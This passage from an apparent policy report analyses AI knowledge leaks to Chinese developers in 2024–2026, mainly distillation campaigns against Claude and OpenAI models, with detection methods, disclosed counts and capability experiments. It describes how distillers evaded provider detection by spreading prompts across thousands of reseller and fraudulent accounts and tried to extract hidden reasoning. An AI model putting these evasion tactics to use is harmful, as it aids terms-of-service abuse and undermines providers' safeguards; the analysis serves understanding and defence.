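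This rule is sensible, because without it any company could punish a competitor for hiring well. Eight departures are also not eight separate signs of a plot, since colleagues often leave together for the same pay offer or out of the same frustration. But the rule makes small leaks hard to prove. xAI could check its own records for downloads, but most of the evidence of what happened to the information was inside OpenAI. A plaintiff can normally demand such evidence only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Lin ruled that xAI's allegations were insufficient, not that no secrets moved. Apple, which has accused at least eleven former employees in its own suit against OpenAI, will face the same difficulty if it can't say what OpenAI did with the information.

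Researchers also move between countries, and Toner testified that they frequently carry algorithmic secrets with them in their heads. Nobody can count these secrets, only the researchers who move. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had co-written papers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and roughly a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Many of these institutions were universities, where researchers publish most of what they learn.

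Relatively few of the best-known researchers have moved back to China, either. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there. These figures are evidence against the idea that Chinese laboratories depend mainly on people returning from American ones. Toner likewise warned against assuming that China's progress rests on theft, because its scientists are innovative. But the 13 who left could still have known a great deal, and neither study measured what knowledge anyone took with them.

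### How much ten insights are worth

Savings in computing power multiply. If one method cuts the computing power needed to train a model by 10 percent, 90 percent remains, and a second independent method cuts 10 percent of that. With ten such methods:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A company that learned all ten would need about 65 percent less computing power for the same result, or could do about 2.9 times as much with the computers it had. Any one alone would look trivial, because a company could roughly match a 10 percent saving by buying slightly more chips.

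Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a factor of 2.9 equals about a year of progress.

But this assumes that the company knew none of the methods, could use all of them, and lost nothing by combining them. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

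| Ten methods that each save 10% in the laboratory that found them | Computing power saved | Gain | Equal to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are independent, new to the rival and usable | 65% | 2.9 times | 12 months |
| They form five pairs, and both methods in a pair remove the same waste | 41% | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| The rival had already discovered six of them | 34% | 1.5 times | 5 months |
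| Seven need a piece of software that the rival lacks | 27% | 1.4 times | 4 months |
| Each saves only 2% on models of the size the rival builds | 18% | 1.2 times | 2 months |

If several of these problems occur at once, the ten insights may be worth only a few weeks. But a single leak can also make other knowledge usable. If the rival already has seven methods that it cannot use without the software, getting the software would cut its computing needs by about 52 percent, the combined savings from all seven, even if the software saved nothing by itself.

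Real progress seems to have depended more on a few large advances than this arithmetic suggests. Ho and colleagues' data implied that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over those eleven years. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time. These improvements accounted for less than a factor of 10. From other published work, they estimated that the improvements they had not tested added less than another factor of 10.

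Most of the rest came from one change, replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, so competitors could read about it. That weakens the case for worrying about small leaks. But the smaller improvements still mattered when combined. A hundredfold gain, the upper limit of what Gundlach and colleagues attributed to them, equals about 44 independent savings of 10 percent.

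They also found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power, while many smaller improvements help about equally at any scale. The benefit of a leaked method can therefore depend on how much computing power the recipient has. If a secret method's advantage grew with the tenth root of computing power, a laboratory with a thousandth of the inventor's computing power would get only about half the advantage, because 1,000 to the power of 0.1 is about 2. A small company may gain more from a collection of ordinary tricks than from a breakthrough that it lacks the computing power to exploit.

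The study's period ended in 2023, before companies made large gains by training models to reason at length. Companies also publish less than they did in 2017, so the next advance on the scale of the transformer might stay secret for its first year. If so, one conversation with a former employee could matter more than everything Ding copied.

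## Copying AI capabilities through model outputs, 2024–2026

A company can also learn from a competitor by distilling the competitor's AI model, which means training its own model on that model's answers. It can do this without hiring anyone or taking a document. Since early 2025, American companies and officials have accused many of China's leading AI developers of distillation on a huge scale.

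### From a prompt to a changed model

Researchers call the two models in distillation the teacher and the student. The distiller sends the teacher a prompt, such as a programming problem, and saves the reply. The prompt and the reply together make one training example. A training program then runs the student on the same prompt and records how probable the student finds each successive token of the teacher's reply. (A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than an English word.) The program combines these probabilities into a number called the loss:

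loss = −ln(p₁) − ln(p₂) − … − ln(pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student assigns to the first token of the reply, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on. A token with a probability of 10 percent adds about 2.3 to the loss, while one with 50 percent adds only 0.7. The program calculates how each of the student's weights affects the loss and changes them all slightly to reduce it. After many thousands of examples, the student's answers resemble the teacher's, even on some questions that nobody asked the teacher.

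Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner. In that version, the student model learned from the probabilities that the teacher model assigned to every possible answer. Someone who buys a model's answers over the internet usually gets only the finished text, which contains less information. The most useful text is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, so OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, hide much of it.

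Most distillation is ordinary practice. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models for research. Wildeford pointed out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Google Cloud and OpenAI offer distillation as a service. But the companies' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model.

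Toner described this to the Senate as a breach of contract. It is less clear whether it is also theft, but Toner thought it might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. Anthropic also accuses the resellers who supply the distillers of using false identities and stolen credit cards. That would be a much clearer offence, but it would be illegal regardless of what the buyer did with the answers.

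Distillation cannot fully copy a model. The teacher model's replies show only how it behaves on the questions it was asked. The developer also needs a capable student model, and must still design it, obtain the chips and train it on trillions of words of text. According to Toner, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of this work. Someone who stole a competitor's model weights could skip nearly all of it.

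### Finding a campaign among ordinary requests

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a prompt similar to those the distillers used, in which Claude is told to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any honest customer might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

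To avoid detection and get around a ban on sales to China, the distillers mostly bought access through resellers that spread the requests over thousands of accounts, so each account may send very few. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026. That is an average of four per user over two days, too few to exceed any sensible threshold for a single account. Other campaigns sent more requests per account. Anthropic's figures work out at about 13 per account per day for Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, and more than 800 for the Chinese technology group Alibaba on its busiest day. But a programmer using an AI agent can also generate hundreds of requests in a day, so even Alibaba's rate does not prove distillation.

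A hypothetical example shows why providers have to link accounts. Suppose a provider has ten million users, and a campaign controls 4,000 of the accounts. If one honest user in 1,000 happens to send prompts that fit the suspicious pattern on a given day, the provider will flag about 10,000 honest users along with the campaign's 4,000 accounts. It then keeps only the flagged accounts that share a payment card or network address with other flagged accounts. If one in 1,000 of the flagged honest users does so by chance, only about ten of them will remain, along with most of the campaign's accounts.

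Linking accounts by shared cards and addresses works less well if the resellers also serve ordinary customers, as Anthropic found they do. Those customers' accounts share these details with the distillers' accounts only because they use the same reseller, so the provider may count their requests as part of the campaign. Linking accounts removes random coincidences, but not this error, which can affect many accounts at once.

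Anthropic had better evidence of who was behind the campaigns it disclosed in February. It traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and matched technical data from other requests to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. When Anthropic released a new model, a third Chinese company, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right, there is little doubt that the companies acted deliberately, because they sent millions of similar prompts through false accounts.

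Distillers also divide their requests among several providers, so each American company may see only part of a campaign. For this reason, US agencies have urged the companies to share what they know. The agencies also advised them to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the answers less useful for training. A customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without being told.

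### What the companies counted

In February Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported the same month that one campaign against its Gemini model had used more than 100,000 prompts, according to Computer Weekly.

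In June Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about a bigger campaign, alleging that people working for Alibaba had extracted more than 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September Anthropic was reporting much higher numbers. The table shows the counts from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
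|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Together they total about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. The figure for Alibaba alone had grown by more than 120 million since June. Even at the campaign's peak of almost 3 million exchanges a day, that increase would have taken about six weeks, so it may include older traffic that Anthropic only later linked to Alibaba, as well as new traffic.

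These are counts of exchanges, not of training examples. Moonshot, for instance, passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but any it didn't save would not have improved its models. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its own AI research, which may have helped it a good deal, but in a different way from distillation.

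The counts may also be too low. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Those conversations may have been ordinary work, so a provider looking for suspicious prompts would have had no reason to notice them.

Outsiders cannot check these numbers because only Anthropic has the records. The company competes with those it accuses, has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and has argued that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. Lawfare reported that in the June letter the company asked the government to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese laboratories. All this is a reason to want more evidence than Anthropic has published, though it does not make the counts wrong.

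OpenAI published even less. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, described the July attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. According to Johnson, OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence. OpenAI had found 15,000 suspicious users in all and said it was unclear whether all their activity was related.

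### What the US government alleged

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, made the first general accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memo to the heads of federal agencies. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (PBS, 2026). But he also wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

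In July Kratsios became more specific. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a very large model that anyone could download. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic's September disclosure does not clearly support this claim. It says Moonshot's campaign targeted Opus, a different line of Claude models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The government may have had other sources, but it did not publish them.

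The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

Some of the dates in this advisory cannot be right. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek could not have used any of these to train the original V3 or R1, and the last two had not been released by mid-2025. Only the older GPT-4 models on the list were available early enough.

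DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those, which would explain part of this. They may also have merged separate lists of what DeepSeek used and when. Either way, the list is poor evidence that the original R1, released in January 2025, was a product of these twelve models, though most people would conclude that from it.

The list for Moonshot has a different problem because it includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that lets anyone use and build on them. OpenAI had therefore already given away nearly everything a company could take by training on the model's outputs. These mistakes do not refute the rest of the advisory, since Anthropic's figures come from its own records, but they suggest that the agencies collected examples more carefully than they checked whether each one was a violation.

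The agencies added that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness alone would not break the 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft, since a government can know about something without supporting it. Anthropic's findings also count somewhat against the idea that Beijing directed the campaigns. The customer requests that Moonshot passed on to Claude included surveillance records from a user who Anthropic thought was probably connected with the Chinese military. DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers building a system for a Chinese police bureau. A government directing the campaigns is unlikely to have wanted an American company to receive this material.

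### Replies from China

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusation when TechInformed reported it. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime, along with other companies, three months later.

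The Chinese government calls the charge "groundless", according to Fortune (2026). Its fullest reply came after the release of Kimi K3, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, which Toner's research centre has translated. The ministry said the Americans had no evidence and no legal basis for sanctions, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research.

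The ministry was partly right about the evidence, since the American government had published almost none. But Anthropic had by then given the numbers of accounts and dates and explained how it identified three of the companies, and the ministry addressed none of this. It argued instead that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This argument is weaker if, as Anthropic reported, MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new model.

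The complaint of a double standard is stronger. Many Chinese models are free to download, and some of their licences allow distillation, so an American company that distils them may not be breaking any rule. But as Computer Weekly noted, the American developers have themselves been widely accused of stealing their training data. That affects how much sympathy they deserve, but not what their terms of service forbid.

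ByteDance, the large Chinese company that owns TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If so, each company chose for itself whether to distill, and ByteDance's leaders thought they were giving up something valuable.

### How much capability moves

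DeepSeek itself ran one of the clearest experiments on this, reported in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained two copies of a medium-sized model that Alibaba had released. It trained the first by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. It trained the second by distillation, using about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The distilled copy solved about 73 percent and was also well ahead at programming.

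This is strong evidence that distillation can improve a model more than a moderate amount of independent training. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had access to all of R1's reasoning, and it had already done the reinforcement learning that made R1 a good teacher. The researchers thought that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

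*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that used American models as teachers. Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on answers from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on the harder problems of a test called MATH.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
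| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Google's model | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Anthropic's model | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from OpenAI's model | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The student improved greatly on the easy problems, and nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning. On the hard ones, reasoning added only one to five percentage points to what the student had learned from plain answers. The untrained model's score below 1 percent on primary-school arithmetic reflects its habits more than its ability, since Meta's own tuned version of the same model scored about 78 percent. On GSM8K, the student probably learned mainly to work through problems step by step, using knowledge it already had. Summaries of the reasoning taught the student less than the full text but still helped, so a company that publishes only summaries reduces the leak without stopping it.

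The student's size also matters. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained four students of different sizes to match a teacher's probabilities. The table shows how many percentage points each gained on an olympiad problem test and a programming test.

| Size of the student (weights) | Olympiad problems | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +4.3 | +3.7 |
| 1.7 billion | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| 4 billion | 0.0 | +1.8 |
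| 8 billion | −1.0 | +0.6 |

The larger students still had plenty to learn. Before this training, the one with 4 billion weights solved only 48 percent of the olympiad problems. The experiment doesn't show that distillation is useless for the far larger models that Chinese companies build. It tested only one method, which outsiders normally can't use because they don't see the teacher's probabilities. The larger students may also have had less to gain because they were closer to their teacher's level, so a Chinese company distilling a much better American model might still gain a lot.

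Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, including in subjects the exchanges barely covered. This would be the most relevant evidence, because Anthropic can train on its models' full reasoning and knows what the distillers took, but it published no figures. Wildeford, a forecaster who takes the threat seriously, thought the amount of capability transferred was unclear and disputed. Another model's answers can interact unpredictably with the rest of a developer's training data and do not always improve the resulting model.

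### The "critical core" of Chinese AI?

The three agencies, by contrast, wrote that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns showed that distillation was "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development, "not a supplement" to it.

Whether the scale was large depends on the comparison. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they came to:

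16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens of general text in pretraining, the first stage of training. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, only about 0.2 percent of that amount. But 16 million is also 20 times the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to make its distilled models much better. On the same assumption, the 190 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September would be about 2.5 percent of the pretraining text and nearly 240 times the number of examples.

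The second comparison is more useful because developers use distilled answers mainly in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good material can greatly change a model's behaviour. But it still overstates what the companies gained, because many of the exchanges were not training examples, and the two-hundredth batch of programming problems improves a student model much less than the first.

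The totals also don't show the large differences between companies. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples. DeepSeek may have taken more from other American companies, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing. By July it was taking far more, but that was eighteen months after it released R1.

In April Toner had told the Senate that distillation clearly helped Chinese developers but was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American companies so closely, and that several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, were at least as important. Toner had only the February counts to go on. The number of exchanges later reached twelve times those counts, which is a good reason to think that distillation mattered more by the autumn. Anthropic took an intermediate position in February, writing that Chinese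 advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

The number of exchanges a company collected, however large, cannot establish the agencies' claim that distillation was the core of a model's development. A company that collects 151 million exchanges evidently thinks they are worth having, but they cost little compared with training a leading model, so collecting them would make sense even for a modest improvement. Establishing the claim would require knowing how good the model would have been without distillation. The companies could find out by training the same base model with and without the American answers, as DeepSeek did in a similar comparison using Alibaba's model, but they have good reason not to publish the result.

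Until somebody publishes such a test for a leading model, Toner's view fits the evidence better. Distillation requires a capable student model, and the Chinese companies built theirs with their own engineers and a great deal of computing power. The experiments show that distillation can then save a developer much of the work of teaching the student to reason. That could save a company months in catching up, even if distillation was not the main reason it had come close enough to try.

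## Judging the AI leaks together in 2026

By autumn 2026, the suspected leaks from American AI companies included copied documents, break-ins, researchers who had changed employers, and nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude. A government that wants to know whether these amount to a major transfer can count them, estimate how much work they saved the recipients, or track how far Chinese models trail American ones.

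### Counting the incidents

Counting the incidents is the simplest method, but they have no common unit. A researcher who remembers one important result may be worth more to a competitor than a million exchanges, and a stolen folder may contain nothing useful.

Even a count of exchanges depends on which disclosures the analyst includes. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, used Anthropic's February and June disclosures to put the total for four Chinese companies at 44.8 million or more. Anthropic's September disclosure had already raised the number to about 190 million, for a partly different set of companies.

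Exchanges also vary in length. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is an average of 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so assuming 2,000 would understate the size of the campaigns by a factor of five to twelve.

CNAS argued that each company's share would exceed the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 "by orders of magnitude". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put that data at 6.4 billion tokens. If the three accused companies had split the exchanges equally, each would have received 8 to 21 times as much, which is only about one order of magnitude more. DeepSeek's actual share was less than 4 billion tokens, on Lambert's figures.

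The true volume is probably larger than any of these counts, as CNAS says, because they include only campaigns that somebody detected and disclosed. Many customers also reach American models through cloud companies, some of which promise not to show the developer what customers write. But nobody knows how much larger the true volume is, and a rising count may only mean that detection has improved. If Chinese companies ran 100 campaigns every year, and American companies detected 10 percent of them one year and 30 percent the next, the count would triple.

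### Estimating the work saved

Estimating the computing power or time that each leak saved would make leaks through documents, people and distillation comparable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attempts this for companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, including several Chinese developers. It tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the computing power these companies need several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

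The evidence behind this guess varies widely. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's smaller models, the apparent saving was several-fold on a test of hard science questions but at least a hundredfold on a mathematics test. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of how the institute built it, so distillation contributed at most a six-fold saving.

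"Several-fold" can also mean very different amounts of time. At the rate of improvement in training methods that Ho and colleagues found up to 2023, a twofold saving equals eight months of progress and a fivefold saving equals about nineteen months.

Developers disagree about where the large gains come from. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other models, wrote that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point and that the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but American models may have helped with that stage too. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that DeepSeek effectively used Claude to grade its own model's answers. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the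 likely effect of the campaigns in the February disclosure "very mixed", because the companies had used Claude for different things.

Epoch AI was more doubtful about knowledge that spreads when researchers change jobs or talk to each other. Such knowledge moves in both directions, as the leading companies also learn from the Chinese models that anyone can download. MiniMax and Zhipu still used much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. This suggests that leaks had not replaced most of their research, though leaked results may have helped them choose better experiments.

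The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in their summary that distillers see "significantly shorter" development times and lower costs, but gave no figure for either. CNAS pointed out that outsiders cannot measure the saving by training a Chinese model with and without the American answers, because they don't have the model, its training data or a full set of the distilled answers. The experiment would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Adding up the estimates for separate leaks could count the same method twice, because two leaks may both contain it.

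### Watching the gap

Anyone can measure the gap between published American and Chinese models without knowing about the leaks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests into one score. According to SCSP, which read the values off a chart, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025.

Other indexes show different gaps. In April 2026, Stanford University's yearly AI report concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). Stanford used Arena scores, which rate models' performance relative to each other (Rogelberg, 2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S.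 Model Level* (2026) put Moonshot's newest model 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Index | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | September 2023 | About 26 points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2025 | About 3 points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | November 2025 | About 9 points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2026 (Claude Fable 5 against Kimi K3) | 5 points |
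| Arena scores | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | December 2026 | 11 to 12 points |

The scales differ, so the last row does not mean that the gap doubled after the summer. Small differences on one scale are also unreliable. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek's R1 a score of 139, with a likely range of 137 to 141, and that range is wider than the three-point gap of January 2025.

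A gap in months is easier to interpret than one in points. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen. A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had been four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. This implies that the best closed models were improving by about two points a month. At that rate a 5-point gap would be two or three months, compared with about four at the slower pace of 2025.

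The timing does not fit a simple story in which copying closed the gap. The three agencies dated the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024", but most of the narrowing since 2023 had happened by then. During 2025, when they say the campaigns were under way, the gap grew from about 3 points to 9. It shrank again in 2026, when the numbers of reported exchanges were much higher, as one would expect if distillation helped. Distillation may have helped in 2025 too, because the gap might have grown faster otherwise, but nobody can observe what would have happened without distillation.

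SCSP warned that "convergence does not establish causation", because test scores can't separate copied ability from a company's own progress. Chinese laboratories do make progress of their own. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributed R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek did reinforcement learning, and described Moonshot's method of making many AI agents work together as homegrown. Fedasiuk favours sanctions for fraud, but expects that stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress, not end it.

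A rival can also catch up by learning that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team had only limited public information, according to Epoch AI. Several competitors released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. An analyst who knew only the dates might have suspected a leak in both cases.

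CNAS considered whether the areas in which Chinese models have progressed could reveal copying. These models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Programming and science skills may be easier to distil, but a company short of computing power would also choose to focus on them. The pattern therefore fits copying and deliberate focus equally well.

Work saved is the closest of the three measures to the question of harm, but outsiders have the least data on it. The incident counts show that some Chinese companies made a sustained effort. The gap limits claims about how much the leaks achieved, since American companies kept a lead on most of these indexes despite them. The limit is loose because the gap does not show how large the lead would have been without the leaks.

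### From companies to the state

Even a large transfer would not show what the Chinese government intended. The Soviet radar belonged to the state, so building it was a government decision. The accused AI developers compete with each other in what CNAS calls one of China's "most cutthroat markets", and each has its own reasons to copy the best models available.

CNAS nevertheless saw signs of "possibly coordinated" efforts, because the three companies in Anthropic's February disclosure had targeted different abilities in a similar way. Its own research suggests a simpler explanation, which is that companies buying from the same market will use similar methods without any coordination. Chinese developers can buy access to American models from an established market of resellers, many of which use the same two free software packages. One reseller claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients.

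The three agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than that it coordinated them. A government may know about a campaign, tolerate it, support it or direct it, and each of these requires more evidence than the one before. Knowledge alone would not break the 2015 pledge, and under the general rules of international law it does not make a private company's conduct the state's own.

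The Chinese state plausibly knew about the leaks. CNAS cites a congressional finding that some resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which must cooperate with the security services. But those networks also carry traffic for an enormous number of ordinary customers, so the finding shows that the state could have found out, not that it helped.

The evidence that Beijing tolerated the campaigns is somewhat better. Anthropic publicly named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February, and both were still collecting its models' answers in July, so Beijing had five months to intervene if it disapproved. But a statement on an American company's website is weaker notice than a confidential request with evidence attached, and Chinese officials may have dismissed it as a competitor's complaint. In September, a foreign ministry spokesperson urged Washington to stop making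 "unfounded accusations" and credited China's progress to "self-reliance", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026).

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found another possible link to the state. It described published Chinese research on distillation, some of it about avoiding detection. People affiliated with the armed forces, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote much of this research. This is good evidence that Chinese military researchers want to use the technique. If somebody showed that their methods, money or orders reached the companies, it would also be evidence that the state directed the companies.

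Just Security considered distillation, smuggled chips and the use of data centres abroad together, and concluded that the problem was "not a single breach, but a persistent pattern". Reagan argued similarly from the "totality" of Soviet missile-defence work. Combining the AI cases is reasonable when judging harm, because a company can use smuggled chips to train on distilled answers, and each makes the other more valuable. The pattern is weak evidence of intent, however, since it includes many actors and some conduct that was legal at the time.

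Chinese writers have drawn the same kind of inference about the United States. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treated the American companies' disclosures, the White House memo and related policies as signs that Washington was using the issue of distillation to align its agencies and Congress. The inference has the same flaw, because a real series of distillation campaigns would have prompted all of these steps without anyone planning them together.

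### What the 2026 talks covered

The two governments had a forum where they could have discussed all this. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), they agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. In September they set up a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" instead of AI. Neither description mentions theft, trade secrets or distillation, nor does the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

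US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in November, before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other to serious incidents. Such incidents might conceivably include the theft of model weights, but would not include a researcher changing jobs.

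Washington dealt with theft separately. Fedasiuk recounts that Bessent himself had threatened sanctions in July against Chinese laboratories that built their models on "theft". The three agencies published their accusations less than three weeks before the September agreement. Keeping the subjects apart may have protected the safety talks from a dispute that neither side was ready to settle. It also left the two governments with no agreed procedure for discussing small or doubtful leaks, as far as the public announcements show.

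Some Americans would prefer no formal agreement. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommended talking without signing anything, because cheating on an AI agreement would be easy and hard to detect. It cited the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew while other countries kept their promises. This is a strong objection to limits on AI development, which would hold back whichever side obeyed them. It applies less to a no-theft commitment, because American companies could go on developing AI as before. The main danger would be that the promise made them careless about security.

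### Three rules for a no-theft commitment

If the two countries made a no-theft commitment, they would need a rule for small violations. The comparison below is original to this report and uses invented numbers. Neither government has proposed it.

- Under a threshold per incident, a country may respond only if a single theft saves the recipient at least eight weeks of work.
- Under a cumulative threshold, it may respond once the estimated savings from all thefts over twelve months reach ten weeks.
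- Under a duty to explain, three suspected thefts within a year oblige the other government to account for them by a deadline. A response may follow if it refuses or if its explanation proves false.

The last of these adapts Baker's 1992 criterion by adding a duty for the accused government.

Suppose American investigators report ten suspected thefts in a year: five distillation campaigns, three researchers who left with files, and two break-ins. Each report has a 60 percent chance of being right, which means that a theft took place and the Chinese government supported it. Each such theft saves the recipient two weeks. A report that is wrong adds nothing to the total. The expected saving is:

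10 × 0.6 × 2 weeks = 12 weeks

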